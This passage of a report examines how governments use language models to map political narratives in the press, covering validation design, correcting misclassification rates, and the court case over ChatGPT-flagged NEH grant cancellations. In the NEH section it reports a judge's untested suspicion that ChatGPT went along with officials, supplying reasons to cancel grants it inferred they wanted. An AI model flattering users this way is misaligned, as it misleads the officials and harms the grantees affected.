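The readers agreed more with each other and became more confident, but their labels were no closer to the reference labels. Of the 51 labels they changed, 19 moved to the label that matched the outlet's leaning, 19 moved away from it, and 13 went from one non-matching label to another. The model's labels matched the outlet's leaning only 49% of the time, and the readers' confidence rose by about the same amount whether or not the model's label matched.

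Longer explanations had more influence. Readers changed 37 of 186 labels after a three-point explanation and 14 of 186 after a single sentence. Among readers who had first disagreed with the model, 42% adopted its label after the longer explanation and 15% after the shorter one.

Every reader in the experiment saw a model's answer, so some of the changes may come from reading the snippet a second time. For eight of the 60 snippets, GPT-4o gave different labels with the long and the short explanation, although the difference between the two groups remained when the team excluded these. An outlet's general leaning is also a crude guide to a snippet of about 77 words. Two trained researchers who labelled the 60 snippets did far better than the crowd workers. They agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.87 and matched the outlet's leaning on 90% and 82% of the snippets. Professional analysts might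 also be better at resisting a model's suggestion, but the experiment did not test that.

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), a study of coders who work with a model's suggestions, found that people tend to adopt the suggestions and that their labels then vary less. Agreement between coders normally suggests that the labels are reliable. But when the coders have all seen the same suggestions, their agreement is a good sign only if the model judges better than people do, which is usually what the agency is trying to find out. If a ministry's analysts approve or correct the model's labels, they may report rising agreement year after year while the errors stay the same.

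### A sound test

An agency can avoid most of these problems with a test of manageable size. Suppose a ministry wants a model to find the narrative "Western sanctions will backfire" in pro-government and opposition newspapers in two languages.

The ministry should start with the codebook. Desai and colleagues recommend writing one, training the coders, having several of them code each text, measuring their agreement with a statistic that corrects for chance, and discussing disagreements to sharpen the definitions. For example, if the coders disagree about a column that blames sanctions for high gas prices but still supports the sanctions, the ministry can add a rule for such columns. It should not reuse these practice texts in the test, because both the coders and the prompt will have adapted to them.

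For the test, the ministry needs a random sample from each of the four groups of newspapers, including articles the model left unlabelled. It should add some deliberately difficult articles, such as an angry column about gas bills that never mentions sanctions, or a report that quotes a sanctions critic in order to rebut them. These show whether the model detects the narrative or just a hostile tone. The ministry should score them separately because they are not typical of the press.

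Half of the coders should support the government and half the opposition. They should work alone, without seeing the model's labels, and with the names of outlets and parties hidden where possible. The ministry should then publish the agreement within each camp and between the two. If agreement is 0.7 within each camp but only 0.4 between them, the camps have a political dispute over how to apply the codebook, and no model can settle it.

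The ministry can also compare the model with the range between the two camps. Suppose government supporters find the narrative in 18% of the opposition's articles, opposition supporters find it in 12%, and the model finds it in 24%. The ministry can then see that the model applies the label more often than either camp, without deciding which camp is right. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* proposes a related method that calculates upper and lower bounds for a result without assuming that every text has one correct label.

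The ministry should report the model's false labels and missed labels separately for each side and each language. It should also run swap tests for party names, outlet names and language, because the coders' politics cannot affect the results of these tests.

The published results should include the exact prompt, the model version, how software turns the model's answers into labels, and what happened when the model refused to answer. Desai and colleagues found that one team discarded texts that triggered a content filter, while another repeated the question until it got a number. If the model refuses more often on articles about one party, discarding the refused articles would skew the map before anyone calculates an error rate.

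The ministry has to repeat the test with new articles whenever it changes the prompt or the supplier changes the model. For nine of the tasks that Desai and colleagues reviewed, the researchers had improved their prompts by trial and error against reference labels. A score on the same labels is then too high, because the prompt has been fitted to them. With public collections such as *PolyNarrative*, a newer model may also have seen the texts and their labels in training. Recent articles that nobody has labelled before avoid both problems. Once they have been labelled by hand for the test, the ministry can also use them to correct the totals on its chart.

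Having people code the sample would cost little compared with a national monitoring system. The Delaware team estimated that one crowd worker could label 1,000 posts for about $130. Trained coders reading whole articles would cost many times more, but the ministry would need them only for the sample.

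## How labelling errors become false findings

A narrative map reports totals, so the damage from labelling errors depends on whether they cancel out. Random errors make two groups look more alike, while having more false positives than missed articles makes a total too high. *Estimating and Correcting for Misclassification Error in Empirical Textual Research* describes both effects and notes that human research assistants cause them too. When a narrative is rare, an excess of false positives is hard to avoid because far more articles lack the narrative than contain it.

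### A false gap between two sides

In a hypothetical example, an agency collects 50,000 articles from newspapers on side A of a political divide and 50,000 from side B. On each side, 2% of the articles carry a hostile narrative, and the model finds 90% of these. It also wrongly flags 1% of the other articles on side A and 4% on side B. The party-name and emotional-wording tests suggest that this kind of skew is possible.

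| | Side A | Side B |
|---|---|---|
| Articles with the narrative | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Correctly flagged | 900 | 900 |
| Wrongly flagged | 490 | 1,960 |
| Total flagged | 1,390 | 2,860 |
| Precision | 65% | 31% |

The agency reports that side B publishes twice as much hostile content as side A, though both publish the same amount. The usual scores don't reveal the error, because accuracy is 97% and kappa is about 0.56, within the range of agreement between Upravitelev and colleagues' two human coders. An analyst who read 20 flagged articles from each side would probably notice a problem, since about 13 of side A's would be correctly flagged but only about six of side B's.

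### Working back to the true rate

If the agency knows the model's error rates, it can calculate the true rate from the flagged rate. The formula uses sensitivity (also called recall) and specificity, the share of articles without the narrative that the model does not flag. Here sensitivity is 0.90, and specificity is 0.99 for side A and 0.96 for side B.

The flagged articles include those that carry the narrative and that the model found, plus those that don't carry it and that the model flagged anyway:

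flagged rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Collecting the terms that contain the true rate gives:

flagged rate = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true rate + (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this formula in 1978 for medical screening tests, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for language models. It restores the correct answer on both sides:

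- Side A: (0.0278 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.0178 / 0.89 = 2%
- Side B: (0.0572 + 0.96 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.96 − 1) = 0.0172 / 0.86 = 2%

The agency must measure the error rates separately for each side. If it used the average false-positive rate of 2.5% for both, the formula would give 0.3% for side A and 3.7% for side B. The false gap would grow from twofold to more than elevenfold.

### What the correction costs

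The agency can only estimate the error rates, by having people code a sample. Suppose coders read 500 articles from side B that don't carry the narrative, and the model had flagged 20 of them. The estimated false-positive rate is 4%, with a margin of error of

1.96 × √(0.04 × 0.96 / 500) = 0.017

or 1.7 percentage points. The real rate could therefore be anywhere between 2.3% and 5.7%. At 2.3%, the corrected share of hostile articles on side B is about 4%, and at 5.7% it is zero. The same exercise for side A gives a range of about 1% to 3%. The agency can no longer claim that side B is worse, but it can't claim that the sides are equal either. To get side B's corrected rate to within half a point, coders would have to read about 8,000 articles without the narrative.

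An error in the sensitivity matters much less here. If the model really found only 80% of side B's hostile articles, the corrected rate would rise from 2.0% to 2.3%. Most of the hand-labelling should therefore go into measuring false positives. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposes allocating the hand-labelled examples in a way that narrows the margin of error.

Small hand-labelled samples have produced impossible or inconclusive corrected results. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) estimated specificity for one collection of films from only three hand-labelled examples, and three of the four corrected rates were negative. In *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026), which hand-checked 48 cases per group, the corrected difference between two groups was somewhere between −15 and +20 percentage points. *Bias and Uncertainty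 in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) explains that the formula is also unstable when the model is poor at the task, because sensitivity and specificity then add up to little more than 1 and the formula divides by a number close to zero.

A less laborious way to test the claim that side B publishes twice as much is to have coders read 500 flagged articles from each side and count how many carry the narrative. They would find about 65% on side A and 31% on side B, give or take four points. That puts the number of correctly flagged articles between 840 and 960 on side A and between 780 and 1,020 on side B, so the twofold gap disappears. This check does not cover articles the model overlooked, so an agency would still need to read some unflagged articles in case the model misses more on one side.

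### How often conclusions change

Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often labelling errors lead to wrong conclusions in social science. The title is a play on "p-hacking", the practice of trying different analyses until one gives a statistically significant result. The researchers took 37 labelling tasks from 21 datasets, including party manifestos, tweets and news articles, and wrote 2,361 hypotheses that could be tested with the labels. One was that Conservative manifestos in Britain contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones. Eighteen models produced 13 million labels, using five to seven prompts for each task. The researchers tested every hypothesis with the human labels and again with each set of model labels, and counted how often the conclusions differed.

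| Result with the model's labels | GPT-4o | Llama 3.2 (1 billion parameters) |
|---|---|---|
| Found a difference where the human labels showed none | 26% | 26% |
| Missed a difference that the human labels showed | 32% | 59% |
| Found a difference in the opposite direction | 4% | 16% |
| Overall risk of a wrong conclusion | 31% | 50% |

The overall risk of a wrong conclusion gives equal weight to hypotheses where the human labels show a difference and hypotheses where they don't. GPT-4o had the lowest risk of the 18 models. The risk was as low as 5% for detecting humour, but above 65% with some models for political ideology and for the framing of an issue, which are closer to narrative mapping. High F1 scores offered limited protection. In one task, some models with an F1 of 0.93 still led to the wrong conclusion half the time.

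Changing the model or the prompt could create, hide or reverse a difference between groups. For 94% of the hypotheses where the human labels showed no difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant one. Where the human labels did show a difference, at least one combination hid it in 98% of cases and reversed it in 68%. Even with only the seven best models, some combination invented a difference in 70% of cases and hid one in 68%. An official who wants to show that the opposition repeats foreign propaganda could keep changing the prompt until the results supported that claim, and each prompt would look reasonable. The best protection is to choose the model and prompt before seeing any results, and to publish the results from every combination tried.

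The 31% figure may be somewhat too high for a careful agency today. Baumann and colleagues counted a conclusion as wrong when the model's labels and the human labels gave results on opposite sides of the usual significance threshold. The risk was highest, at around 70%, for results close to that threshold, where a second team of human coders might often have disagreed with the first. The study also treated the human labels as free of error, and its newest models date from 2025. However, the researchers removed texts on which the human coders disagreed, which should have made the tasks easier for the models.

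The same kind of problem appears with newer models. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera (2026), in *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research*, tested models including GPT-5.5 on three political datasets and found that the choice of model can reverse the direction of a result. One dataset consists of tweets by members of the US Congress, which researchers had labelled as civil or uncivil to compare the parties. For 46% of the tweets, at least one of six models gave the wrong label, so a party comparison could depend heavily on which model a researcher used.

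### Exaggerated effects

Labelling errors can also distort the size of a difference when its direction is right. Baumann and colleagues found that when analyses using GPT-4o's labels correctly detected a difference and its direction, the estimated size was off by 40% on average.

Chatterjee's comparison of experts' and models' ideology labels shows how large the exaggeration can be. The labels run from 0 for left, through 1 for centre, to 2 for right. When positive tone towards Donald Trump rose by one standard deviation, a typical increase, the experts' labels moved 0.043 to the right. Labels from Llama 3.3, which had received no labelled examples, moved 0.106, about two and a half times as far. Labels from a version of GPT-4o-mini trained on the experts' labels moved 0.045. A ministry using Llama's labels would conclude that praise for Trump is a much stronger sign of a right-wing article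 than the experts' labels indicate.

Chatterjee also found that F1 scores do not predict this kind of exaggeration. Llama had a higher F1 than the untrained GPT-4o-mini (0.55 against 0.50), yet the effects estimated from its labels were the most inflated. For a group of topics about elections and campaigns, labels from both untrained models produced a significant effect of tone on ideology, while the experts' labels produced none.

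These results need some caution because an earlier version of the study reached nearly the opposite conclusion about training. That version, which Chatterjee published at a workshop in July 2026, used 1,265 articles instead of 9,830. Its trained model showed effects that were absent from the experts' labels, which Chatterjee took as a sign that training had taught the model a false shortcut. The larger sample is better evidence, but the reversal shows that such estimates can be unstable. In both versions, Llama also measured the articles' tone, which might exaggerate the link between tone and Llama's own ideology labels.

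### Combining human and machine labels

Statisticians have developed methods that use a small hand-labelled sample to correct a large set of machine labels, without first working out sensitivity and specificity. Prediction-powered inference is the simpler of the two main ones. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) lists uses that include estimating how common a disease is from medical images and a few confirmed diagnoses. For side B, it works like this:

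1. The model labels all 50,000 articles and flags 5.72% of them.
2. People label a random sample of 500 articles, without seeing the model's labels. They find the narrative in 10, or 2.0%.
3. The agency checks how many of those same 500 articles the model flagged. Suppose it is 29, or 5.8%.
4. The model therefore overstated the share by 3.8 points in the sample. The agency subtracts this from 5.72% and gets 1.9%.

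A more general version has a setting, λ (lambda), that controls how much weight the model's labels receive:

estimate = λ × (model's rate in all articles) + (human rate in sample − λ × model's rate in sample)

Setting λ = 1 gives the calculation above, and setting λ = 0 uses only the human labels. As *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains, the estimate is right on average for any fixed λ, even if the model is badly biased.

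For side B, the margin of error depends heavily on λ. The 500 human labels alone give an estimate of 2.0% with a margin of 1.2 points. Adding the 50,000 machine labels with λ = 1 widens the margin to about 1.7 points. With λ at about 0.3, the best value for this example, the margin falls to just over 1 point, about the same as adding 180 hand-labelled articles instead. In a simulation with a much more common category, *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) also found that the method was nearly unbiased, but that poor machine labels added little information.

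Design-based supervised learning, which *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (2023) introduced, is designed for regressions, such as a comparison of the two sides that allows for the type of newspaper. It goes as follows:

1. The agency draws a random sample for people to label and records each article's chance of selection. The chances may differ, so it can choose flagged articles more often.
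2. It fits a statistical model that predicts the human label from the language model's label and other facts about the article, such as its side. It fits this model on one part of the sample and applies it to another part, so that no article influences its own prediction.
3. Each article that nobody read gets the prediction as its label. Each article that people read gets a corrected label, which is the prediction plus (human label − prediction) / chance of selection.
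4. The agency runs its regression on the corrected labels.

The division in step 3 lets each sampled article represent those nobody read. If an article had a 1% chance of selection, the prediction was 0.3 and the coder found no narrative, its corrected label is 0.3 − 0.3 / 0.01 = −29.7. This is meaningless for one article, but the errors balance out across the whole collection, so the agency can use corrected labels to compare the two sides, but not to decide whether a particular columnist repeated a hostile narrative.

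These methods work, though with limits. *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (2025) found that on average both came closer to the right answer than a small set of expert labels alone. Design-based supervised learning did better overall but was less consistent between datasets. Baumann and colleagues found that design-based supervised learning and a similar method greatly reduced false discoveries, but missed real differences up to 60 percentage points more often than uncorrected labels did. On average, 1,000 human labels alone beat every method that used a model, and led to a wrong conclusion about 20% of the time. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera recovered some of the lost precision by feeding labels from several open models into the correction, which gave narrower margins of error than using a single model.

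No correction can fix a bad codebook, because the human labels depend on it too. Halterman and Keith (2025) argue in *What is a protest anyway?* that language models make it tempting for researchers to skip defining their categories, and that vague categories bias later estimates.

### Would better models make the problem small?

Bisbee and Spirling (2025), in *What To Do When Your LLM is Not State of the Art*, argue that misclassification is "rarely going to overturn conclusions". In simulations and a replication of a study of politicians' tweets in 11 countries, they found that errors usually made a difference between groups look smaller than it was, and that a standard correction largely fixed this. Their argument holds for the direction of a difference when a model has the same error rates on both sides. For example, if 2% of side A's articles and 4% of side B's really carried a narrative,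 and the model caught 90% of these and wrongly flagged 4% of the rest, it would flag 2,860 of 50,000 articles from side A and 3,720 of 50,000 from side B. A chart of these counts would correctly show the narrative as more common on side B, but by 30% instead of 100%.

Other evidence favours the optimists. *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (2026) compared a language model with the usual way of inferring people's race from their surname and neighbourhood. The older method understated racial gaps, and the language model's labels came closest to the truth on outcomes tied to where people live. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* found a close match between recent models and people, which also favours the optimists.

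But the optimists' case depends on errors being similar across groups. Bisbee and Spirling acknowledge this and insist that researchers need a hand-labelled sample to check. In one of their examples, GPT-4 mislabelled 15% of inoffensive social media posts and 34% of offensive ones. They found that the standard correction might fail or overshoot in such cases.

Rare narratives are also a much harder test than the tasks in most of these studies. Suppose the agency switches to a better model that finds 95% of hostile articles and has a quarter of the old false positive rate, 0.25% on side A and 1% on side B. The table shows how many articles each model would flag on side B for every one it flags on side A. The correct ratio is always 1, because both sides carry the narrative equally often.

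| Share of articles with the narrative | Original model | Better model |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.13 | 1.03 |
| 2% | 2.06 | 1.34 |
| 0.2% | 3.54 | 2.70 |

The better model makes the problem small for the common narrative. But for the rarest one, side B still appears to publish almost three times as much hostile content, even though the model is 99.4% accurate. Rare narratives are typical of this work, and some were rare even in *PolyNarrative*, whose team selected articles that resembled the codebook.

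The error rates in this example are invented, but real ones are no more reassuring. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) tested whether GPT-5.4 could tell when two comments on a scientific paper were similar. It recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and wrongly matched three of 94 others. With those error rates, if a narrative appeared in 2% of texts, nearly two-thirds of the texts the model flagged for it would be flagged wrongly. Three mistakes are too few to estimate the rate precisely, and the true rate could be below 1%, but even then about a quarter of the flags would be wrong. *Using Large Language Models for Qualitative Analysis can Introduce Serious Bias* (2023) found that three older models applied rare labels to interviews far too often, and that in many cases their errors depended on who was speaking.

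*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* does not settle whether the two are equivalent for rare narratives, because it used only 100 texts per task. A narrative in 2% of articles would appear about twice in such a sample. In the task most similar to narrative mapping, finding texts about "Western dysfunction", the three human coders agreed on 89% of the texts on average, but their Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.39, because most of the agreement was about texts that clearly lacked the theme.

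*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* offers an honest way to report how common a rare narrative is. The researcher first identifies the texts that people could reasonably label either way, using disagreement between several models to find likely candidates and checking a random sample by hand. Counting none of these ambiguous texts as having the narrative gives a lower bound on its share, and counting all of them gives an upper bound. If 800 of side B's 50,000 articles clearly carry the narrative and another 1,500 are ambiguous, the share lies between 1.6% and 4.6%. An official who sees that range can tell that most of the uncertainty is about what counts as hostile, and that a better model would not remove it.

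### Trends that come from an update

The same arithmetic applies when an agency compares two months instead of two sides. Suppose it monitors 10,000 articles a month, and 2% carry the narrative every month. In June the model finds 180 of these 200 articles and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, for a total of 278. In July the supplier updates the model, which still finds 180 but now wrongly flags 2.5% of the rest. The total rises to 425, and the chart shows a 53% increase in hostile content, although the true number is still 200. If an election campaign began in July, analysts might wrongly attribute the increase to it. An update that made the model more cautious could make a continuing hostile campaign look as if it had ended.

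The agency may not know that the model has changed. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) warns that commercial models can change without notice and that researchers may struggle to recover an old version. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera note that OpenAI's model names ending in "latest" always point to the newest version. Even when the supplier announces a change, it may retire the old model before the agency has compared it with the new one.

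An agency can detect a change in the model by relabelling the same few hundred articles every week with the same prompt. Because the articles stay the same, a sudden rise in the number flagged means the model has changed. When the agency knows about an update in advance, it can relabel June's articles with the new model. If June's total also jumps to about 425, the July increase came from the update.

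It can also avoid the problem by running an open model on its own computers, as Timoneda and Vallejo Vera recommend, where nobody else can update it. This solves only part of the problem, because the news changes too. *Prompt Selection Matters* (2024) points out that a model may label older posts better than newer ones, since its training text includes the older ones. If campaigners adopt a slogan that the frozen model has never seen, the share of hostile articles it finds might fall from 90% to 60%. The monthly total would then drop from 278 to 218 even though the campaign was as active as before. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) recommends continually repeating the comparison with human labels, which is necessary for frozen models too. Each period needs its own hand-labelled sample, because a correction calculated in June does not fit articles published in July. Design-based supervised learning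 has the same limit, since it assumes the whole collection is available when the researcher draws the sample.

Repeating the analysis with a different kind of classifier is another useful check. *Elite political incivility is rising across democracies* (2025) used GPT-4.1 to measure rudeness among politicians, then repeated the analysis with a smaller open model that nobody can update remotely. The odds of incivility still rose with the second model, but by 9% per standard deviation of time instead of 15%. Three of the study's four main findings held up.

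All these checks require the agency to keep the articles, which may conflict with data protection. Under a three-month retention limit like that of Britain's Counter Disinformation Data Platform, analysts who noticed in autumn that totals had jumped in March could not relabel the February posts to find out why.

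## How a label becomes a government decision

A mistaken label does little damage until an official acts on it. Officials can brief a minister, publish a rebuttal, ask a platform to review a post, propose sanctions, withdraw funding or act against the writer. Most of the documented cases show no sign that a language model was used. The main exception is the cancellation of American humanities grants in 2025, and court records show almost every step of it.

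### Briefings, rebuttals, referrals and sanctions

A briefing can have drastic effects even though it has no legal force. On 4 December 2024 Romania's president declassified intelligence reports on the first round of the presidential election, and two days later the Constitutional Court annulled the vote. The reports mainly concerned networks of TikTok accounts, paid influencers and cyberattacks, and nothing in them indicates that a language model was used. The Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, later said that courts should not annul elections on classified intelligence alone. A narrative chart would be even weaker evidence, because it shows how often claims appear but not who coordinated them.

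Publishing a rebuttal is the mildest way for a government to use a label. In 2018 Alex Aiken, who ran the British government's communications, said that after air strikes on Syria the Rapid Response Unit noticed people searching for phrases such as "false flag". The government's account barely appeared in the results, so the unit pushed it to the top within hours. This was years before officials had usable language models. A wrong label does little harm when the response is a rebuttal, because readers can still find the original article, with an official page beside it.

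Britain's monitoring unit also refers posts to platforms, which decide what to remove. It is not publicly known whether a language model helps pick the posts. Referrals are hard to challenge because officials act through the platform rather than directly against the author. In the United States, two states and five social media users sued over federal officials' contacts with platforms about Covid-19 and elections. The Supreme Court ruled in *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024) that they could not sue, largely because they could not show that government pressure, rather than the platforms' own policies, had caused particular removals.

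Sanctions come closest to punishing a narrative. The EU banned the Russian state broadcasters RT and Sputnik in March 2022, and its General Court upheld the ban that July after examining what RT France had broadcast. In December 2025 the EU froze the assets of Jacques Baud, a commentator and former Swiss colonel, and barred Baud from travelling in the Union. The Council of the EU called Baud a mouthpiece for pro-Russian propaganda. As an example, it cited the claim that Ukraine had engineered its own invasion to join NATO, which is the kind of claim that codebooks list. The Council did not mention a language model in its published reasons. A match with a codebook entry should not be enough for sanctions, because the Council must also show that a person supports Russian actions that threaten the EU or its partners.

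### 1,162 grants and one question

The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) is a US federal agency that pays for research, books, archives, exhibitions and films. Expert panels, staff and an advisory council consider each application before the chair decides. In January 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to end funding connected with diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). The orders did not define DEI, as scholarly associations that later sued point out in the American Council of Learned Societies' *Memorandum in Support of Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026). NEH staff rated every grant that was made since January 2021 as high, medium or low for promoting DEI and related causes, or as "N/A".

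On 12 March 2025, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) met the agency's leaders. President Trump had set up DOGE to cut spending. Neither man had worked in government or with humanities grants before. Fox had already searched the grant descriptions for words such as "tribal", "gay", "immigrants" and "melting pot", and sorted the results into "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants".

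Fox then gave ChatGPT, one at a time, the short descriptions of 1,162 of the grants that the staff had rated "N/A". For each, Fox asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" and required a yes or no and an explanation of fewer than 120 characters. Fox did not define DEI, and later testified to not knowing how the model understood it.

McMahon (2026), in *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, the federal court's ruling on the cancellations, lists many of the answers. ChatGPT said yes to all of these:

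| Project | ChatGPT's reason, in brief |
|---|---|
| A whaling museum's pavilion for a full-size whale skeleton | The experience would be inclusive |
| Repairs to the oldest Dutch colonial building in Albany, New York | It celebrates the architecture and culture of the period |
| A scholarly edition of laws inscribed in classical Rome | It adds to the understanding of Roman history and law |
| Digital copies of Boston Pops concert broadcasts, 1958–1979 | It shares cultural heritage |
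| A history of the plastics industry's influence on city building codes | The industry influenced municipal officials |
| A documentary on the 1873 Colfax Massacre of Black Americans | The event affected Black civil rights |

The words "at all" in the prompt meant that almost any humanities project could qualify, because the humanities are about people and their cultures. McMahon also suspected that ChatGPT had inferred from the repeated requests that the officials wanted reasons to cancel grants, and had supplied them. This is plausible because language models tend to go along with users, but nobody tested it. An evaluator could do so by running the same descriptions with a written definition of DEI, and again with a question about an unrelated category.

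Fox merged ChatGPT's answers with the staff's ratings into one spreadsheet, in which 1,057 grants had a "Yes" for DEI. That total includes the grants that the staff had rated high and some they had rated medium or low, so ChatGPT flagged fewer than 1,057. If Fox sent it only the "N/A" grants, the totals in the case imply roughly 700 yes answers, or about 60% of the 1,162.

Michael McDonald, the agency's acting chair, received the list with a "DEI Rationale" column and did not know that ChatGPT had written most of the entries. On 1 April, McDonald asked DOGE to spare the projects whose rationale showed no DEI component, but conceded that the decision was DOGE's. Fox and Cavanaugh refused. Lawyers later showed McDonald some of the rationales, and he disagreed with several, including one that classified a project to digitise African-American newspapers from California as DEI.

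The two officials then reviewed the grants that neither the staff nor ChatGPT had flagged, and cancelled most of those too because the previous administration had awarded them. The final list had 1,477 cancellations. About 40 grants survived, including grants for the papers of George Washington and Thomas Jefferson. The often-quoted figure of 97% is the share of active grants that DOGE ended, not the share for which ChatGPT answered yes.

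Cavanaugh testified that a grant related to DEI could not go on the list to keep. If DOGE cancelled all 1,057 grants that ChatGPT labelled as DEI, it also cancelled about 420 without the label and kept about 40. A grant without the label would then have had only about a 9% chance of being kept.

Fox sent the cancellation letters from an email address outside the agency's usual system, over McDonald's typed name. The letters cited the president's agenda and the agency's new priorities. They mentioned neither DEI nor ChatGPT, so recipients did not know there was a label to dispute. When grantees sued, the government first gave the court 27 documents, none of which described how officials had chosen the grants. The court ordered it to search again in December 2025. The government then produced about 3,700 more documents, which revealed the use of ChatGPT.

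### The ruling

On 7 May 2026 Colleen McMahon, a federal judge in New York, ruled for the grantees on three grounds. Congress had given the power to award NEH grants to the agency's chair, not to DOGE. The cancellations violated the First Amendment, which protects free speech. They also violated the constitutional guarantee of equal treatment, because officials had chosen which grants to cancel based on the race, religion, sex or other protected characteristics of the people the grants concerned.

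The government argued that ChatGPT was responsible for any sorting by viewpoint. McMahon answered that ChatGPT was "the Government's chosen instrument". Officials had picked the tool, written the prompt, set the criterion and adopted the answers as their reasons. Fox had called the answers an intermediate step, but the government could not identify a case in which Fox had read a rationale, disagreed and spared the grant. Fox had also endorsed particular answers under oath, saying, for example, that a film about Jewish women's slave labour during the Holocaust was DEI because it focused on Jewish culture and on women's voices. McMahon compared the government to lawyers who file briefs with citations invented by AI and then blame the software.

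The government's best free-speech argument was that it did not have to pay for every kind of expression. In *Rust v. Sullivan* (1991), the Supreme Court let the government withhold family-planning money from programmes that included abortion. McMahon found that case different because Congress itself had set the limit on abortion. Congress had set no such limit on humanities grants, and had told the agency to support work reflecting the diversity of American culture. DOGE had withdrawn money already awarded because it believed the projects expressed a view the administration disliked.

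ChatGPT's errors did not help the government. The whaling museum had expressed no view on DEI, but officials punished it as if it had. "It did not matter whether the characterization was correct," McMahon wrote. The ruling relies on *Heffernan v. City of Paterson* (2016), in which the Supreme Court looked to the officials' motive and let a police officer sue over his demotion, even though the superiors who demoted him had wrongly believed that he supported a candidate for mayor.

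McMahon treated the lack of review only as evidence that the officials had adopted ChatGPT's answers as their own. The ruling does not establish that an agency breaks the law merely by following a model unchecked, because McMahon did not decide whether the cancellations were arbitrary under the Administrative Procedure Act, the law American courts usually use to judge whether an agency reasoned properly. Careful checking would not have saved this policy, since an official who read every application and then cancelled the ones with a disfavoured viewpoint would also have lost.

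The court ordered the government to withdraw the cancellations but not to pay the grants immediately. The government appealed on 6 July 2026, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's history of the case, *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities*. On 5 August McMahon ordered 2.5% of the restored money held back for possible lawyers' fees. The case was still open that month.

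An appeals court could overturn the ruling without considering the use of ChatGPT. The government argues that grant disputes belong in the Court of Federal Claims, and two emergency orders the Supreme Court issued in 2025 give this some support. McMahon held that those orders did not cover constitutional claims. It is also debatable whether the prompt sorted by viewpoint. A book attacking DEI would "relate" to it too, so the prompt may have sorted by subject matter instead. McMahon's reply is that DEI is itself a viewpoint, and that the officials' own words left little doubt about which side they meant to cut. The second point seems stronger than the first.

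### From grants to news articles

Grant descriptions are easier to analyze than news articles. They are short, applicants write them in a standard form, and the agency has all of them. A newspaper article may quote three people who disagree, and the ministry sees only the articles its search terms found. Fox's question was also about a topic, not a claim that a text promotes. The case is therefore not reliable evidence of how accurately ChatGPT would apply a codebook of narratives.

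Each grantee had the right to sue because it had lost money, but a newspaper that appears in a government chart has usually lost nothing that an American court would recognise. In *Laird v. Tatum* (1972), the Supreme Court ruled that people who objected to the Army's surveillance of civilian politics could not sue, because a fear of speaking freely was not enough of an injury.

The way the officials worked does carry over. They used a category that nobody had defined and a threshold so low that nearly everything crossed it. Upravitelev and colleagues' annotators had a similar problem when they judged whether a claim "could plausibly function" as disinformation. If a ministry asks whether each article relates at all to undermining trust in public institutions, an accurate report about deaths in a badly run hospital would get a yes.

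The spreadsheet also made the work look more thorough than it was. The one-line reason beside each grant suggested that somebody had read it, and the one senior person in a position to object didn't know otherwise. The federal memorandum on neutral AI, M-26-04, would probably not have prevented any of this, since the officials supplied the category themselves. McMahon's reasoning about responsibility should also apply to narrative maps. If a ministry writes the codebook, chooses the model and puts the totals in a briefing, it will struggle to blame a slanted map on the model.

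### Visa holders and protesters

Reports that the American government uses AI to screen individuals' posts are partly confirmed. In March 2025 Axios reported that the State Department was starting a programme called "Catch and Revoke" that would use AI to help review the social media accounts of tens of thousands of student visa holders for apparent support of Hamas. The report relied on officials' descriptions of the plan and did not show how the software worked or which cases had resulted from it.

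A lawsuit by university teachers produced much firmer evidence, though it was about individuals rather than narratives. Officials testified that a team of analysts had worked through thousands of names, many of them from Canary Mission, a website that publishes profiles of pro-Palestinian activists. The analysts wrote reports that went to the State Department. In September 2025 the federal judge William Young ruled that officials had violated the First Amendment by targeting non-citizens for their political speech.

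Rümeysa Öztürk of Tufts University, one of the students the government detained, had co-written an opinion article in the student newspaper. Her case is one of the most direct recent examples of a democratic government acting against an author over a published text, and the government did not need a language model to do it.

Other parts of the screening are official policy. In June 2025 the State Department told consular officers to check student visa applicants' social media for signs of hostility to American citizens, culture, government, institutions or founding principles. Like Fox's prompt, that instruction is so vague that two officers could easily disagree about whether a joke about the president or a post on slavery showed hostility. In October 2025 three trade unions sued the government over its monitoring of visa holders' posts, alleging that it uses AI to find disfavoured views.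 The allegation is not proof, but the NEH case shows how much a court can uncover when it orders the government to hand over its files.

The evidence on protesters is weaker. The Lever, an investigative news site, reported in October 2025 that Immigration and Customs Enforcement had a $5.7 million contract for software from Zignal Labs, which uses AI to sort large numbers of social media posts. The contract shows that the agency can search protesters' posts, but not that a model has labelled anyone's opinions or that officials acted on the result. The nearest documented use of a language model against protest is the Chinese case that OpenAI disclosed.

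An error matters more when officials screen individuals than when they chart totals. If a model wrongly flags 1% of 100,000 visa holders, it puts 1,000 people under suspicion. Missed cases can offset wrong flags in a total, and statistical corrections can make the total more accurate, but neither helps the people wrongly flagged.

### A human decision on paper

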